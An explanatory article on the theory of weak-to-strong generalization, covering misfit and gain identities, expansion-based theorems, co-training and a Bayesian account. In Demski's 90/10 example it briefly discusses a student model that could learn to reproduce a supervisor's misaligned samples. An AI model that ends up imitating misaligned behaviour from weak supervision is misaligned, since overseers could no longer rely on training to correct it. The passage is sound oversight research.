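# Which assumptions are necessary for a student model to provably beat its weak supervisor

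## Students, weak supervisors and two meanings of "necessary"

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model that learns only from a less accurate model's answers becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and reported it in OpenAI's language models. They expected that people would later have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they wanted a small-scale stand-in for that problem.

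Since 2024, several groups have proved that, under certain assumptions, a student must outperform its weaker supervisor. This is odd because training pushes the student towards the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, and a student that matched them perfectly would do no better. Each proof assumes some structure in the data, the student or the training method, but these assumptions have surprisingly little in common. The question is which of them the effect depends on and which only make a proof easier. Answering it requires stating exactly what it takes for a student to win, and being careful about what "necessary" means.

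### The setting

In Burns and colleagues' procedure, a small model, the teacher, learns a task from true labels and then labels examples it has not seen. These outputs are the weak labels (many papers write "pseudolabels"). A larger model, the student, learns the task from the weak labels alone. A second copy of the larger model, the ceiling, learns the task from true labels to show how well the student could have done with good supervision. The experimenters then test all three models on examples whose true labels they know.

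Theoretical papers mostly leave out the ceiling and put few restrictions on where the teacher comes from. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) allows a teacher as crude as a rule that calls a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

The teacher is usually a fixed function of the input, so it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same example. That makes the problem harder than ordinary label noise, where each label has some independent chance of being wrong and a learner can average the errors away. A teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, which a capable student might learn. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) give their student the ability to represent the teacher exactly, because the problem would be much easier if the student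 could not represent the teacher's errors.

### Error, misfit and gain

The teacher $w$, the student $s$ and the truth $g$ are functions from inputs to answers. A model's true error is its distance from $g$ over the whole distribution of inputs. In classification, this is the probability of a wrong answer; in regression, where the answers are numbers, it is the average squared difference. Misfit is the same distance measured between the student and the teacher, so it is the probability that they disagree in classification and $E[(w-s)^2]$ in regression. The term comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024). Gain is the teacher's true error minus the student's, so it is positive when the student is better.

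Suppose the teacher and the student both answer the same 100 yes/no questions, with these results:

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 74 | 12 |
| Student wrong | 6 | 8 |

The teacher gets 80 right and the student 86. Their true errors are 20% and 14%, so the gain is 6 percentage points. They disagree on 12 + 6 = 18 questions, so the misfit is 18%.

Burns and colleagues report a rescaled version of gain, which they call performance gap recovered:

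$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

A value of 0 means that the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling. If the ceiling gets 92 of the 100 questions right, the student above has recovered 6/12, or half, of the gap. If the ceiling gets 98, the same student has recovered only a third. The rescaling helps compare tasks that leave different amounts of room for improvement. For a theorem about whether the student beats its teacher, only the sign matters, and both measures have the same sign as long as the ceiling beats the teacher.

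There is one wrinkle. Charikar and colleagues' theorem concerns one particular teacher and one particular student, but other papers work with averages. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, average both errors over random draws of the training data before they subtract, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, average over random teachers and students as well. A positive average gain leaves room for individual pairs in which the student loses. That is a weaker promise to somebody who has just one teacher and one student. (The two tests that follow work either way, provided one averages everything in them.)

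### When the student wins on yes/no questions

Wherever the student agrees with the teacher, they are both right or both wrong, and those cases cancel when one error is subtracted from the other. Wherever they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Let $m$ be the misfit and let $p$ be the share of the disagreements on which the student is right. Then

$$\text{gain} = mp - m(1-p) = m(2p-1).$$

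So the student beats its teacher if and only if it is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. In the example, it is right in 12 of the 18 disagreements, and 0.18 × (2 × 12/18 − 1) = 0.06, which matches the 6 points.

The formula implies that gain can never exceed misfit. A student that agrees with its teacher everywhere therefore has a gain of zero, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an earlier version of the OpenAI paper, also points out. Too much disagreement also rules out a gain. If the teacher has 20 wrong answers, the student can correct at most 20, so a student that disagrees on 40 or more questions must make at least as many new mistakes as corrections. Between those extremes, the size of the misfit alone does not determine whether the student beats its teacher. A student with the same 18 disagreements, but with 6 corrections and 12 new mistakes, gets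 74 answers right, 6 fewer than its teacher.

The "more than half" rule changes when there are three or more possible answers, because the student and the teacher can disagree and both be wrong. To beat the teacher, the student then only has to be right in more of their disagreements than the teacher is. For example, a student that is right in 40% of the disagreements beats a teacher that is right in 30%, even though 40% is less than half.

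### When the student wins on squared error

Numerical predictions are rarely exactly right, so counting will not do. Split the teacher's error at the student's prediction, $w-g = (w-s)+(s-g)$, then square both sides and average:

$$E[(w-g)^2] = E[(w-s)^2] + E[(s-g)^2] + 2E[(w-s)(s-g)].$$

The left-hand side is the teacher's true error. On the right stand the misfit, the student's true error and a cross term. Rearranged:

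$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2E[(w-s)(s-g)].$$

Gain is therefore positive exactly when $E[(w-s)(s-g)]$ is greater than minus half the misfit. The identity is a step in Charikar and colleagues' main proof. They then show that, under their assumptions, the expectation cannot be negative, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The identity itself follows from basic algebra without those assumptions, and it holds for any three functions with finite squared errors, however the student made its predictions.

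Suppose that on a single input the truth is 0 and the teacher predicts 10. If the student predicts 4, it lies between them, and the cross term $(10-4)(4-0)$ is positive. If the student predicts −2, it overshoots the truth and the cross term is −24, but the misfit is 144 and the student beats the teacher, with a squared error of 4 against 100. If the student predicts 12, it has moved away from the truth. The cross term is again −24, but the misfit is only 4, and the student does worse than the teacher. The test compares the cross term with the misfit rather than with zero because the same negative value can occur whether the student does better or worse than the teacher.

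Charikar and colleagues observed both outcomes in experiments on synthetic data. With the poorer model as teacher, the gain roughly equalled the misfit, so the cross term must have been close to zero. When they had the better model teach the poorer one, the student did worse than its teacher by about the amount of its misfit, which puts $E[(w-s)(s-g)]$ near minus the misfit, well below the threshold.

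The yes/no test is a special case of this one. If we code the two answers as 0 and 1, squared error becomes the error rate. The product $(w-s)(s-g)$ is −1 when the student replaces the supervisor's right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The condition on the cross term then becomes that these new mistakes make up less than half of the disagreements.

Many classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, and neither test covers that loss directly. Xu and colleagues use an exact identity for the Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and the divergence behind cross-entropy. Their identity has the same structure, but its cross term is more complicated.

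Both tests contain $g$, so nobody can apply them with weak labels alone, but they are useful here for checking theorems. For the two kinds of error they cover, any guarantee of gain must come from assumptions that either force the student to be right on most disagreements or keep the cross term above its threshold.

### What it means for an assumption to be necessary

A theorem of the form "if A, B and C hold, then gain is positive" shows that A, B and C are jointly sufficient, but it leaves open what happens when A fails. The claim that students need A in order to win may well be false, and establishing it would take a suitable example or proof. Xu and colleagues, for instance, prove that a student wins if its predictions match an average over the teachers that could have led to it and the teachers vary around that average. They are careful to call the match a sufficient condition.

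An assumption is necessary for the guarantee if the theorem becomes false without it. If a theorem assumes A, B and C, one case where B and C hold, A fails, and the student does no better than its supervisor is enough to show that A is necessary. Showing that A is unnecessary requires proving the theorem from B and C alone, because however many students beat their supervisors without A, another might not.

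An assumption is needed for gain if no student of the stated kind can beat its teacher unless the assumption holds. A single student that beats its teacher when the assumption fails refutes the claim that the assumption is needed, but no number of examples can establish that claim.

| Claim about assumption A | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the guarantee | One case that meets every other condition and shows no gain | A proof of the theorem without A |
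| Needed for gain | A proof that every winning student satisfies A | One student that wins although A fails |

Any assumption that a student must satisfy to beat its supervisor is also needed to guarantee that it will, provided that at least one case meets the guarantee's other conditions without that assumption. The converse is false, because a guarantee can need an assumption even when many students beat their supervisors without it.

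Positive misfit is necessary for gain, because a student with zero misfit gives the teacher's answers (except perhaps on inputs of probability zero) and so has zero gain. Many explanations of the effect give the student some advantage over its teacher, such as a richer model, heavier regularization (a stronger penalty on complicated solutions) or an early end to training. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that no such asymmetry is necessary. In their linear regression problem, the teacher and student share the same model class and training rule, both are trained to convergence, and the student still beats the teacher when the number of weakly labelled examples falls in a certain range. Outside that range their student does not beat the teacher, so removing the asymmetry from another theorem may require adding some other condition to keep the conclusion.

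Both kinds of necessity depend on context, which causes much confusion. Xu and colleagues obtain an inequality between gain and misfit without Charikar and colleagues' assumptions that the student's class of functions is convex and contains the truth. But their inequality holds on average, and it includes a leftover term that must be small before any gain follows. Because this is a different theorem, it does not show that Charikar and colleagues could drop convexity from theirs. A fair test of whether a theorem needs an assumption would remove only that assumption and keep the rest.

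What is "needed for gain" likewise depends on the kind of student and on what counts as success. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) states what it calls a necessary condition for improving the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as resources such as data grow. The condition applies within one model, penalized linear regression on randomly generated features, so a student outside that model need not satisfy it. As stated, the condition is also not required of a student inside the model whose error is always 10% lower than its teacher's but shrinks at the same rate.

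### Four families of assumptions

The existing theorems fall mostly into four families. In the expansion family, Lang and colleagues assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, so a student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many other examples wrong. In the convex-class family, Charikar and colleagues assume that the student picks the function nearest to the teacher from a class that contains the truth and every weighted average of its members. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend this result to cross-entropy and related losses. In the learning-rule family, Wu and Sahai, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025) in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, rely on training methods that learn some directions in the data more readily than others, so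 the student can learn the true signal more strongly, or sooner, than the teacher's errors. In the latent-concept family, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, assume that the student already holds the right concept among several from its earlier training, and that the weak labels, though flawed, indicate which one it is.

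## Why the teacher's labels alone cannot reveal its mistakes

To beat its teacher, a student must reject more wrong labels than correct ones, but it can't tell from the labels alone which are wrong. A small example shows how serious this problem is, even for a student that knows exactly how many labels are wrong.

### Four inputs and one mistake

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, and the true answer to each is + or −. The teacher answers +, +, + and −, respectively. The student is given the information that exactly one answer is wrong, but not which one. There are then four possible sets of true answers, and the teacher's error rate is 1/4 under each. The training data are also the same under each, because the labels come from the teacher, not the truth.

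A student that copies the teacher has an error of 1/4. Suppose that it flips the label of D instead, and so answers + everywhere:

| True answers to A, B, C, D | Teacher's error (+ + + −) | Student's error (+ + + +) |
|---|---|---|
| − + + − | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + − + − | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + + − − | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + + + + | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Flipping A, B or C gives the same average error, and flipping $k$ labels gives $1/4 + k/8$, so each extra flip increases the average error. Choosing which label to flip at random does not help either. The student then finds the teacher's mistake one time in four, so its expected error is 3/8 whichever label is wrong.

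More labels from the teacher would not help. The student already has the teacher's answer to every input, and the teacher's mistakes, unlike random label noise, do not average out.

The same reasoning works for any number of yes/no questions. Suppose the student knows only that the teacher's error rate is $\varepsilon$, and treats all truths with that error rate as equally likely. Each label it changes is then wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. In the formula gain $= m(2p-1)$, where $m$ is the misfit and $p$ is the share of disagreements on which the student is right, the average value of $p$ is therefore $\varepsilon$, and

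$$\text{average gain} = -m(1-2\varepsilon).$$

This is negative whenever the teacher is right more than half the time and the student disagrees with it on any question. In the earlier 100-question example, the teacher made 20 mistakes and the student changed 18 answers. Changing 18 answers at random would have corrected 3.6 mistakes on average and introduced 14.4 new ones. The student corrected 12, so it was either extraordinarily lucky or had some information besides the labels.

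### Every gain has a mirror image

An average depends on which truths one includes and how much weight each gets, but the argument also works without averages. For any student that beats its teacher on yes/no questions, we can construct a rival truth by keeping the true answer wherever the two models agree and reversing it wherever they disagree. The weak labels stay the same, so the student learns the same thing. But exactly one of the models is right on each question where they disagree, so reversing those answers swaps their scores. In the example with 100 questions, the teacher now gets 86 right and the student 80.

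The same construction works for squared error. Reflecting the truth on each input about the midpoint between the two predictions swaps the two models' errors. If the truth is 0, the teacher predicts 10 and the student predicts 4, the midpoint is 7 and the rival truth is 14. The student's squared error rises from 16 to 100, and the teacher's falls from 100 to 16.

A theorem that guarantees gain is therefore false if its assumptions allow both a truth and its mirror image. Fixing the teacher's error rate would exclude the mirror image, under which the teacher is more accurate, but it would not be enough for a guarantee. The four-input example fixes the error rate, and the student still cannot reliably beat the teacher. So the guarantee needs some assumption that connects the truth to the student's preferences. Without one, a student can still beat the teacher by luck, just as a student that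 flips D for no reason is right under one truth in four.

The student needs more than a slight preference for the right function to beat the teacher. Suppose its evidence gives D a probability $q$ of being the teacher's mistake. Flipping D then has an expected error of $(1-q)/2$, which is below the teacher's 1/4 only if $q$ is greater than 1/2. Without evidence, $q$ is 1/4, so even evidence that doubles $q$ only brings the student's expected error level with the teacher's.

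This does not make gain unlikely in practice, because real tasks have structure and nobody thinks all truths are equally probable. The argument shows that a proof of gain must include an explicit assumption about structure. It does not favour any particular structure, so it does not show whether a given theorem's assumption is the right one or just one of several that would work.

### Where the extra information can come from

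All four possible truths fit the teacher's labels equally well, since each disagrees with exactly one of them. Singling one out takes an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. The bias can enter in several places. In the four-input example, any of these could lead the student to answer + on D:

- The distribution of inputs might show that D is a slight variation of A, B and C. This counts against the teacher's − only if similar inputs tend to have the same true answer, so the unlabelled inputs need an assumption to go with them.
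- The student's function class might contain only functions that give every input the same answer. The one closest to + + + − is then + everywhere.
- The learning rule might penalize complicated functions, or stop before the student has fitted the odd label, even though the student could represent all four labels.
- A pretrained representation, the internal description of inputs that a model acquires from earlier training on other data, might place D close to A, B and C.
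- The starting weights might already give + on D, and a limited amount of training on weak labels might not overturn that answer.

These overlap a good deal. For example, a linear classifier on a pretrained representation has a restricted function class, and the representation determines the restriction. Any of them can also do harm. If the teacher's mistake is actually on A, the same bias doubles the error.

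### Two students of the same film-review rule

Lang and colleagues use a film-review example to show how much the choice of student matters. Their teacher looks only for the words "incredible" and "horrible", and for simplicity they assume that no review contains both. The teacher would be wrong about "an incredible waste of two hours", and it gives no label to a review that contains neither word. A student could therefore improve on the teacher by correcting its wrong labels or by labeling the reviews it leaves unlabeled.

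The first student works with word counts. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Training minimizes the student's disagreement with the teacher. One solution is a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. This student fits the weak labels perfectly, so it repeats all of the teacher's mistakes, and it cannot tell positive from negative among the remaining reviews.

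The problem lies partly in the training procedure, not only in the function class. A word-count classifier with sensible weights on words like "superb" and "waste" would be better than a copy of the teacher, but the copy already fits the teacher's labels perfectly, so training does not favor the better classifier. Lang and colleagues point out that changing the training procedure could make a difference, and they mention L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose "incredible" and "superb" often occur together. Getting a total of 2 from one word adds $2^2 = 4$ to the sum, while getting it from both adds only $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so the penalty favors putting some weight on "superb". The student can then make predictions about reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. Whether it also corrects wrong labels depends on details such as the strength of the penalty.

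The second student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Lang and colleagues report that this student improves on the rule where the rule gives a label and does reasonably well elsewhere, although in the worst of five training runs it corrects the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The student could not fit the weak labels exactly, probably because a review calling a film an incredible waste has an embedding close to those of other unfavourable reviews, so copying its wrong label would mean mislabelling some of those too. The expansion theorems make this idea precise.

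Both students can learn from the same labels. The second student's improvement comes from the text SentenceBERT was trained on and from a classifier too simple to isolate an arbitrary word.

The word-count student also shows why an error bound that does not depend on the student cannot guarantee that the student beats the teacher. If a bound covers every student that minimizes disagreement with the teacher, it covers the perfect copy, so it cannot be lower than the teacher's error rate $\alpha$. Lang and colleagues calculate an earlier bound of this kind for their example, assuming equally common classes with equal error rates. On the labelled reviews, the bound is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so if the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student could be wrong up to 64% of the time. On the unlabelled reviews, the bound allows the student to be wrong every time, although random guessing would get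 half of them right.

### A Bayesian account

In November 2025, Abram Demski posted an essay on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The essay treats the student as a Bayesian learner, which assigns a prior probability to each of a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict the data best. If "answer as the teacher does" is among the hypotheses, enough weak labels should give that hypothesis most of the probability, leaving no obvious reason for a strong student to do anything but imitate the teacher.

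Demski's answer starts with the example of a textbook full of typos. If a student considers only grammatical hypotheses and the typos are mostly ungrammatical, the student cannot predict the typos. It has to accept some error on them, and it learns roughly what it would have learned from a corrected edition. In the film-review example, the word-count student's hypotheses include "positive if the review contains 'incredible'", a rule that the sentence-embedding student apparently cannot express exactly.

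A student may have no hypothesis that describes the teacher's behaviour, even if it has all of the teacher's hypotheses and more. Demski imagines a teacher that is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails" and chooses between them again for every label, so its labels look like HTTHT. The student may have both hypotheses and many others, but not "a fair coin". Demski compares this to running old video games on a modern computer, which must be much more powerful than the original console to imitate it faithfully.

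The teacher in this example chooses between heads and tails again for each label. A commenter objected that it produces either all heads or all tails, so it seems unfair to expect the student to have a 50–50 hypothesis. That would be right if the teacher chose only once. Demski agreed that the example was confusing and offered another. In it, 90% of the teacher's samples are aligned (they do what its developers want) and 10% are misaligned. A student with only an "aligned" and a "misaligned" hypothesis will settle on "aligned" because it fits the mixture better. Demski added that this model probably understates the role of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn.

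A made-up example shows how the student wins and how it could fail. Suppose the aligned hypothesis predicts 99% aligned samples and the misaligned one predicts 1%. (If they predicted 100% and 0%, a mixed set of samples would refute both.) After 100 samples, of which 90 are aligned, the student is practically certain of the aligned hypothesis, and if it acts accordingly, it misbehaves 1% of the time instead of the teacher's 10%. But a third hypothesis that predicts 90% aligned samples would make those 100 samples about 1.9 million times as probable as the aligned hypothesis does. A strong enough prior for the aligned hypothesis could outweigh this at first, but every further 100 samples with the same proportions would multiply the third hypothesis's advantage by another 1.9 million, so the student would eventually learn to misbehave as often as its teacher.

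Demski's main prediction is that the student's advantage over its teacher should disappear when a very strong student learns from a very weak teacher, because at some point the student can model the teacher's errors. The argument is informal and assumes the student behaves like a Bayesian and sees enough data. Wu and Sahai's theorem is a reason for caution, since their student can represent the teacher exactly and still beats it.

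The 90–10 example is also easier than the four-input one because its errors are random, so most samples are correct. A student that has learned the 90–10 mixture perfectly could still beat its teacher by always giving the most probable answer instead of sampling. This doesn't work if the teacher always gives the same answer to a given question and is wrong on 10% of questions. The most probable answer to those questions is then the wrong one, and a perfect model of the teacher doesn't help the student find them.

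The student must then rely on its prior to avoid the teacher's mistakes, and much of a language model's prior comes from pretraining. The OpenAI researchers suggested informally that a pretrained student already has the relevant knowledge and that the teacher merely elicits it. Demski infers that such a student can do roughly no better than the best behaviour in its pretraining data, unless the biases of the network's architecture take it further. By the same reasoning, pretraining could backfire if GPT-4's pretraining data contained a lot of text from the fine-tuned GPT-2 that later supervised it. GPT-4 could then easily imitate GPT-2, and its prior would favour GPT-2's mistakes.

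Demski proposes treating weak labels as "virtual evidence" to prevent the student from imitating the teacher in the limit. Virtual evidence shifts the student's beliefs without making any label certain. For example, a label might double the odds of a claim from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 2/3 to 4/5. Endless doublings would still turn the student into a copy of the teacher, so the total influence of the weak labels would have to be bounded. Demski calls the formal details rushed and leaves open how to measure that influence. The bound would protect the student's prior beliefs, so it would help only where those beliefs were better than the teacher's labels.

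## Expansion: wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

The sentence-embedding student could not easily copy the film-review rule's mistakes, and Lang and colleagues generalize that observation in their theorems. The teacher can be any fixed rule that is right on most of the examples it labels in each class, and its mistakes can follow any pattern as long as they lie next to examples that it labels correctly. The student must treat neighbouring examples alike, but its function class need not be convex or contain the true labelling function. The inputs need not follow a Gaussian or any other standard distribution.

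### Neighbours, expansion and robustness

A neighbourhood function $\mathcal N$ gives every example $x$ a set of neighbours $\mathcal N(x)$. The only restriction is that if $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$, then $x'$ must be a neighbour of $x$. For film reviews, neighbours could be paraphrases, or reviews whose embeddings lie within a fixed distance of each other. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N(U)$ of a set $U$ is the union of the sets $\mathcal N(x)$ for all $x$ in $U$.

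Expansion relates two sets of examples, $A$ and $B$. There is $(c,q)$-expansion from $B$ to $A$ if every subset $U$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $B$ has neighbours that make up at least $c$ times that share of $A$:

$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid A)\ \ge\ c\,P(U\mid B)\quad\text{whenever } P(U\mid B)>q.$$

With $c=0.8$, for example, any half of $B$ has neighbours in at least 40% of $A$. The condition doesn't apply to sets smaller than the threshold $q$, which may have no neighbours in $A$.

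A student is fully robust at $x$ if it gives every neighbour of $x$ the same answer it gives $x$. Robustness is a property of the student, while expansion is mostly a property of the data and the teacher.

### Why copying a mistake is costly

The film-review rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive, but it correctly labels the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. A robust student gives both reviews the same label, so if it copies the teacher's mistake on the first, it also mislabels the second and disagrees with the teacher there. If the first review has several such paraphrases, copying the mistake causes more disagreements than it avoids, and a student trained to agree with the teacher will agree more often by labelling all the reviews correctly.

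Turning this into a theorem requires counting neighbours for whole sets, because many wrongly labelled reviews might share the same few neighbours. Lang and colleagues start from the correctly labelled examples. Suppose that, among the examples of one true class that the teacher labels, a fully robust student is right on a share $u$ of those with correct labels. It must also be right on their neighbours, so by expansion it is right on at least a share $cu$ of those with wrong labels. A student that repeats many wrong labels therefore cannot be right on many correctly labelled examples.

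Suppose there are 100 negative reviews, of which the teacher labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and that $c=0.8$ and $q=0$. Then a fully robust student faces these limits:

| Wrong labels repeated (of 20) | Fewest new mistakes (of 80) | Fewest disagreements with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |

A student that labels every review correctly disagrees with the teacher 20 times. If it repeats 10 of the teacher's wrong labels, it disagrees at least 40 times, and if it repeats all 20, it gets every review wrong. Expansion of 0.8 allows a fifth of the mislabelled reviews, which is four, to have no correctly labelled neighbours, so the student could repeat those four wrong labels without getting any correctly labelled review wrong.

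### Theorem 4.1: correcting wrong labels

Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on the labelled examples of one true class, $m$ the student's misfit on them, and $\rho$ the share of them on which the student is not fully robust. The theorem has three conditions:

- The teacher makes some mistakes but is right more than half the time, so $0<\alpha<1/2$.
- There is $(c,q)$-expansion from the correctly labelled examples to the wrongly labelled ones, with $q<\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$. Only certain sets must expand: for each function in the student's class, the correctly labelled examples on which that function is right and fully robust.
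- The student disagrees with the teacher, or is not fully robust, on at most a share $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the examples.

Then

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ m+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

For a fully robust student, the last term is zero. On yes/no questions, the misfit $m$ is the student's new mistakes plus its corrections, and its error is its new mistakes plus the wrong labels it repeats. If the student corrects a share $v$ of the wrong labels, its error is $m-\alpha v+\alpha(1-v)=m+\alpha(1-2v)$. The third condition ensures that the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples, so by expansion $v$ is at least $3c/4$. Substituting this gives the bound.

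Take a fully robust student with $\alpha=0.2$, $c=0.8$ and $m=0.2$. The conditions require $q$ below 0.45 and a misfit of at most 0.32, so the theorem applies, and

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ 0.2+0.2\,(1-1.2)=0.16.$$

The student therefore beats its teacher by at least 4 percentage points in this class. A sharper version of the theorem in the paper's appendix lowers the bound to 0.10. The second row of the table shows this case, in which the student repeats 5 wrong labels and makes 5 new mistakes.

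The bound is below the teacher's error only if $m<\tfrac32c\alpha$, or equivalently

$$c>\frac{2m}{3\alpha}.$$

A student whose misfit equals the teacher's error rate thus needs expansion above 2/3. With $\alpha=0.2$, the sharper version lowers this to 4/7, or about 0.57. A student that follows the teacher more closely needs less expansion, but expansion forces a fully robust student to correct some labels, so its misfit is at least $c\alpha$. The simple bound therefore guarantees a gain for misfits from $c\alpha$ up to $1.5c\alpha$, which is 16% to 24% in the example.

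A small share of non-robust examples is enough to remove the guarantee that the student beats its teacher. With $\alpha=0.2$, each percentage point of such examples adds two thirds of a point to the bound, so 6% of them would raise it from 16% to the teacher's 20%.

All of these quantities refer to the whole distribution, not the training sample. Separate, fairly standard results relate a student's misfit on a sample to its misfit on the distribution.

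### Why only some sets must expand

The proof of Theorem 4.1 needs only one set to expand, the correctly labelled examples on which the trained student is right and robust. The theorem assumes that the corresponding set expands for every function in the student's class because nobody knows in advance which function training will produce.

Only the sets generated by the student's class have to expand, which is a much weaker assumption than requiring every large subset to expand. Suppose 30 of the 80 correctly labelled reviews have no mislabelled neighbours, so the set of those 30 does not expand at all. The theorem can still apply if every function in the student's class that is right on those 30 is also right on most of the other 50, because the class then never generates the set of 30 by itself. The student's inductive bias matters because a more restricted class generates fewer sets that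 have to expand. Having fewer sets also makes it possible to estimate expansion from a finite sample.

### Theorem 4.2: examples without labels

Theorem 4.2 bounds the student's error on the examples of a class that the teacher left unlabelled, using two expansion conditions with the same $c$ and $q$. The sets of unlabelled examples on which functions in the student's class are robustly wrong must expand into the correctly labelled examples. The sets on which they are robustly right must expand into the wrongly labelled ones. Let $\rho_T$ be the share of unlabelled examples on which the student is not fully robust. If $m+\rho_T<c(1-q-\alpha)$, then

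$$\text{error on unlabelled examples}\ \le\ \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho_T+\max\left(q,\ \frac{m-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

With the earlier numbers, a fully robust student is wrong on at most 8.3% of the unlabelled examples, or at most a share $q$ if $q$ is larger.

The theorem requires unlabelled examples to have wrongly labelled neighbours as well as correctly labelled ones, and the proof uses both. If a robust student is wrong on a share $e$ of the unlabelled examples, it is also wrong on at least $ce$ of the correctly labelled ones and right on at least $c(1-e)$ of the wrongly labelled ones. It disagrees with the teacher in both cases, so $m\ge(1-\alpha)ce+\alpha c(1-e)$, and solving for $e$ gives the bound. Without the disagreement on wrongly labelled examples, more of the misfit could come from the student's errors, and the bound would rise from 8.3% to 31%.

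### Theorem 4.3: students that are robust on average

Full robustness is a strong assumption, because a single rare paraphrase that changes the student's answer violates it. Most people who train students on weak labels do nothing to prevent such cases. Theorem 4.3 requires only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours.

A student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it gives a random neighbour of $x$ a different answer from $x$ with probability at most $\eta$. Because the student can now answer differently on some neighbours, the theorem needs a stronger form of expansion that holds even when some pairs of neighbours are ignored. Each pair of neighbours is joined by an edge, weighted by the product of their probabilities, and edges carrying up to a share $\eta$ of the weight attached to $U$ can be removed. Robust expansion requires that, whichever edges are removed,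 the points in $A$ still joined to $U$ make up at least $c$ times as large a share of $A$ as $U$ does of $B$.

Suppose $U$ contains ten equally likely examples, each linked to the same ten members of $A$, and one of these examples is also linked to ten other members of $A$. $U$ then reaches 20 members of $A$ through 110 edges, but removing that example's 10 extra edges, or 9% of the total, cuts this to 10 members. Robust expansion with $\eta=0.1$ therefore counts only 10 members, while ordinary expansion counts all 20.

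With these substitutions, both earlier theorems still hold. If the student gives different answers to a random example and a random neighbour of it with probability $\gamma$, then the fraction of examples on which it is not $\eta$-robust is at most $\gamma/\eta$. With $\gamma=1\%$ and $\eta=25\%$, that limit is 4%, and the bound in the running example rises from 16% to 18.7%. The new bound assumes that robust expansion is still 0.8 after a quarter of the edge weight is removed. A larger $\eta$ would allow more disagreement between an example and its neighbours but make that assumption harder to meet.

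### Older theorems about co-training and self-training

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers examples with two descriptions, or views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it. In co-training, each view has its own classifier, which labels examples to train the other. In one experiment that started from 12 labelled pages, co-training cut the page classifier's error from 12.9% to 6.2%.

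To translate their theory, let the teacher see only the links and the student only the pages, and call two examples neighbours if their page text is the same. The student cannot tell neighbours apart, so it is automatically fully robust. Blum and Mitchell also assumed that the two views are independent once the true class is known. Whether the teacher is wrong then has nothing to do with the page text, so a student that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled examples is also right on 90% of the wrongly labelled ones. That gives $c=1$ and $q=0$, and the sharper version of Theorem 4.1 becomes

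$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \frac{m-\alpha}{1-2\alpha},$$

which is exactly the older result. A student with misfit $\alpha$ makes no mistakes at all. Blum and Mitchell admitted that so strong a conclusion might be a reason to doubt the independence assumption.

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a form of expansion, and also allowed that condition to be limited to sets that the learner's hypotheses can produce. But it assumed that neither classifier is ever confident and wrong. That assumption would rule out most weak teachers, and Lang and colleagues drop it.

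In self-training, a model learns from the predictions of a previously trained one. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a student can improve on such predictions if it is trained both to fit them and to answer consistently on neighbouring inputs. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of each class. Any set of examples no larger than the teacher's worst per-class error must have a neighbourhood more than three times its size. If $c$ is this growth factor, capped at one over the worst per-class error, and $\mu$ bounds the share of inputs that lie too close to another class, then

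$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{teacher's error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

At $c=3$ the bound is no lower than the teacher's error, even if $\mu=0$. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of each class, $c$ can be at most 5, and at $c=5$ the bound is 10% plus $2.5\mu$.

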